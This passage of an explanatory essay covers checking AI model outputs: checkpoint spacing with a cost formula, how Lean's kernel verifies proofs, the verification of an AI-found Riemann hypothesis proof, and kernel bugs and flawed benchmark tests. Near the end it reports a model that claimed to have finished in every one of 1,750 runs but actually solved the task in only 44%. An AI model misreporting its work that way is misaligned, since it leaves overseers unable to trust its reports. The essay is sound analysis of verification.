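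No finite set of tests could give this guarantee for a model that reads its own earlier text. Mohsenvand proves this by constructing a model whose slight bias towards a wrong answer grows as the text gets longer. For any finite set of tests, one can set the bias so that it first causes an error just beyond the length of the longest test.

The guarantee also holds despite the rounding differences that make hosted models' output vary at temperature 0. On every view, the right token's score was higher than every other token's by at least 3.02, so the choice cannot change unless some score moves by at least 1.51. Changing the batch size moved no score by more than 1.09.

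Mohsenvand proved these theorems in Lean, but did not prove the correctness of the software that lays out the grid and moves between cells. An ordinary program does the same arithmetic far faster than the model, which took a median of seven seconds per division. The result is interesting mainly because it shows that a trained network can be exact if someone divides its work into steps with finitely many possible inputs and tests every input.

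### How often to check

Most long tasks have no such finite table, but a checker can still catch errors before they spread. Zhao and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on their 16-step arithmetic chains, of which GPT-6 Astra completed 51 in 100 unaided. They checked the running result after every four steps. The system saved each correct result as a *checkpoint*, and when a result was wrong, it returned to the last checkpoint and repeated the four steps. With this procedure, one chain in 100 failed.

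Checking too often wastes checks, while checking too rarely means repeating many steps after each error. Suppose a chain has *n* steps, the model errs on each with probability *e*, and a perfect check costs as much as *c* model calls. A segment of *k* steps is right with probability (1 − *e*)^*k*, so it takes (1 − *e*)^−*k* attempts on average. Each attempt costs *k* + *c*, and there are *n*/*k* segments, so the expected cost is

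(*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − *e*)^−*k*.

For 16 steps and GPT-6 Astra's error rate of 4.9%, the formula gives these costs, measured in model calls:

| Steps between checks | A check costs 1 call | A check costs 4 calls | A check costs 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.6 | 84.1 | 286.0 |
| 2 | 26.5 | 53.1 | 159.2 |
| 4 | **24.5** | 39.1 | 97.8 |
| 8 | 26.9 | **35.9** | 71.7 |
| 16 | 38.0 | 44.7 | **71.5** |

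Zhao and colleagues measured the compute used at each of these three values of *c*, and the best intervals were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as the formula predicts. If errors are rare and checks take fairly little compute, the best interval is approximately √(*c*/*e*). A check that takes as much compute as one call is then worth running about every 100 steps at an error rate of 0.01%. The best interval doubles if the check takes four times as much compute or if the error rate falls to a quarter.

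Engineers have long used a similar rule to decide how often a program should save its work in case the computer crashes. The interval in that rule is longer by a factor of √2, because a crash is noticed immediately and wastes half a segment on average, whereas a wrong step here goes unnoticed until the next check and wastes the whole segment. The rule for checks assumes that each check takes a fixed amount of work. If the work is instead proportional to the segment's length, checking every step is best.

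Zhao and colleagues also had the model answer each step 15 times and took the most common answer. This voting solved all six chains they tried but took 240 calls per chain, while checking every four steps took the equivalent of about 25 calls.

The check relied on exact code that combined the steps of each segment into one formula. Suppose each step keeps only the last two digits of its result, and one step multiplies by 3 and adds 4 while the next multiplies by 7 and adds 1. Together they multiply by 21 and add 29. Starting from 15, the two steps give 49 and then 44, and the combined formula gives 344, which also ends in 44. The same code could have combined all 16 steps and found the answer without the model. The experiment therefore supports the rule for spacing checks, but it does not show that such a check will exist for a task that needs a language model.

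The chained mathematics problems, where another call to GPT-6 Astra judged each answer, are closer to that situation. Step-by-step checking got all 70 chains right, compared with 65 for a single call per chain. But a procedure that fails on 4% of chains would still get all 70 right about once in 17 attempts, so the result does not show that step-by-step checking is nearly perfect. It also used about 3,200 input tokens per chain, compared with 1,300 for the single call.

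### What a proof kernel does

A proof assistant such as Lean checks mathematical proofs exactly, whatever their subject. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), explains in the talk *Lean* that people and AI models can use any amount of automation to find a proof, but a small program called the *kernel* has to accept the result.

The kernel receives the proof as one fully explicit expression. It checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, and does no searching of its own. For example, a proof might apply the theorem "if *n* is even, then *n*² is even" to the number 6 and conclude that 36 is even. The kernel checks that the theorem has a proof, that the expression includes a proof that 6 is even, and that putting 6 in place of *n* gives exactly the stated conclusion. If any check fails, it rejects the whole proof.

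Checking by a kernel makes very long proofs possible. Someone who makes one mistake in every 10,000 pages has about a one in 70 billion chance of writing 250,000 pages without a mistake. A kernel, like any reliable checker, rejects a mistake and the author tries again, so the author's error rate affects the time needed but not the correctness of what passes. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that in September 2026 dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in eleven days to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

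### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The 1859 Riemann hypothesis concerns the infinite sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … and is the simplest case of the generalised hypothesis, whose proof would make Miller's primality test correct without assumptions. Levent Alpöge found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), there was no paper for people to read because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

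Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any proof that an AI writes in Lean. In Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the release, the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared mathematical library, Mathlib, and other Lean users answered all four:

1. **Is the formal statement the right one?** The statement was already part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it.
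2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **Does the code prove that statement?** The community put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is identical to it. This rules out a library that changes a key definition so that the hypothesis becomes trivially true.
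4. **Is the proof valid?** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several other checkers that different people had written in different programming languages. They worked from an exported file that contained only the proof, so no code in the 17 million lines could interfere with them.

Running different checkers on many machines protects against both chip errors and programming mistakes, for the same reason that a second kind of processor exposed the Pentium flaw. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent.

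On the same day, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil reported that several readers had found problems in it with the help of AI models. The much longer Lean proof was easier to verify than the one written for people, although it helps readers far less in understanding why the hypothesis is true.

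### When the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, produced with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* explains that the file exploited a fault in Lean's kernel. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the faulty kernel could have accepted a proof of anything. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

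According to the release notes for the corrected version (Lean, 2026), the trick also worked on users who ran one of the comparison tools later applied to the Riemann proof. A separately written checker, nanoda, did not have this fault but had an unrelated one, and Kumar showed that a single file could exploit both. Using different checkers protects well against accidents, since an ordinary mistake is unlikely to trigger faults in two programs at once. It protects less well against a person or an automated search looking for an invalid proof that both will accept.

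A fault can also lie outside the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a short nonsense proof that Lean marked as correct. Lean allows a proof to rely on the result of running compiled code. In one extreme case, a function that extracts part of a text was defined to return an empty text, but its compiled version returned the whole text. Together, these results "proved" that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction. The kernel worked properly, and printing the theorem's assumptions would have shown an extra one about compiled code.

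### When the specification is wrong or incomplete

A kernel checks a proof against a formal statement, but it cannot check whether the statement is the one people intended. The lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* identifies translation from ordinary mathematics into Lean as the step where an error can lead to a checked proof of the wrong theorem. Suppose someone wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which *p* + 2 is also prime. If the formal statement has "*p* or *p* + 2 is prime" instead of "*p* and *p* + 2 are prime", an easy proof will pass, because there are infinitely many primes.

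A formal proof can likewise differ from the written proof it accompanies. Torres describes an October 2026 paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof released with an OpenAI result about fluid flow does not correspond to the written proof. Checking the Lean proof therefore does not show whether the written proof is correct.

A specification can also be right but cover only part of a program. De Moura describes how an AI model rewrote zlib, a widely used program for compressing files, in Lean and proved the new version correct for every input. *who watches the watchers* reports that its author then tested the program on many malformed files. One 156-byte file triggered a memory error in the software that runs all Lean programs. The part of the program that reads archives also used a file's stated size without checking it.

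Software developers use tests more often than proofs, and a test can reject a correct program. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that uses tests to decide whether a model's change to a Python project works. According to Codersera's *AI Agent Benchmark Roundup May 2026* (2026), OpenAI audited the hardest problems that models had not solved and found flawed tests in 59.4% of them. Many of these tests rejected correct solutions. On some tasks, the rejection rate for right answers in the odds formula for imperfect checkers is therefore close to 100%. Retrying until such a test passes can only waste effort or select a wrong answer that happens to pass.

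Ran and colleagues found similar faults in an older set of 670 multiple-choice problems about the atmosphere. Nineteen of the 67 templates behind the problems had defective answers. When they removed these templates, models that had to compute their answers scored 6 to 18 points higher. The multiple-choice format also hid some wrong calculations, because a model whose result was not among the options often picked the nearest one, which was sometimes right.

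Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends asking separately whether a check ran properly on the intended work and whether its verdict distinguishes good work from bad. A model's report that it has finished establishes neither. In one set of 1,750 runs, a model submitted work every time, but an external check found that it had solved the task in only 44% of its runs.

Some tasks have no exact checker. No program can confirm that a summary is fair, or that a formula suits the weather conditions described in a problem unless someone has already worked out the answer. A program also can't confirm that a formal statement expresses what people mean. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts could check this by reading one statement and the definitions behind it, and they had done so before Alpöge's proof existed.
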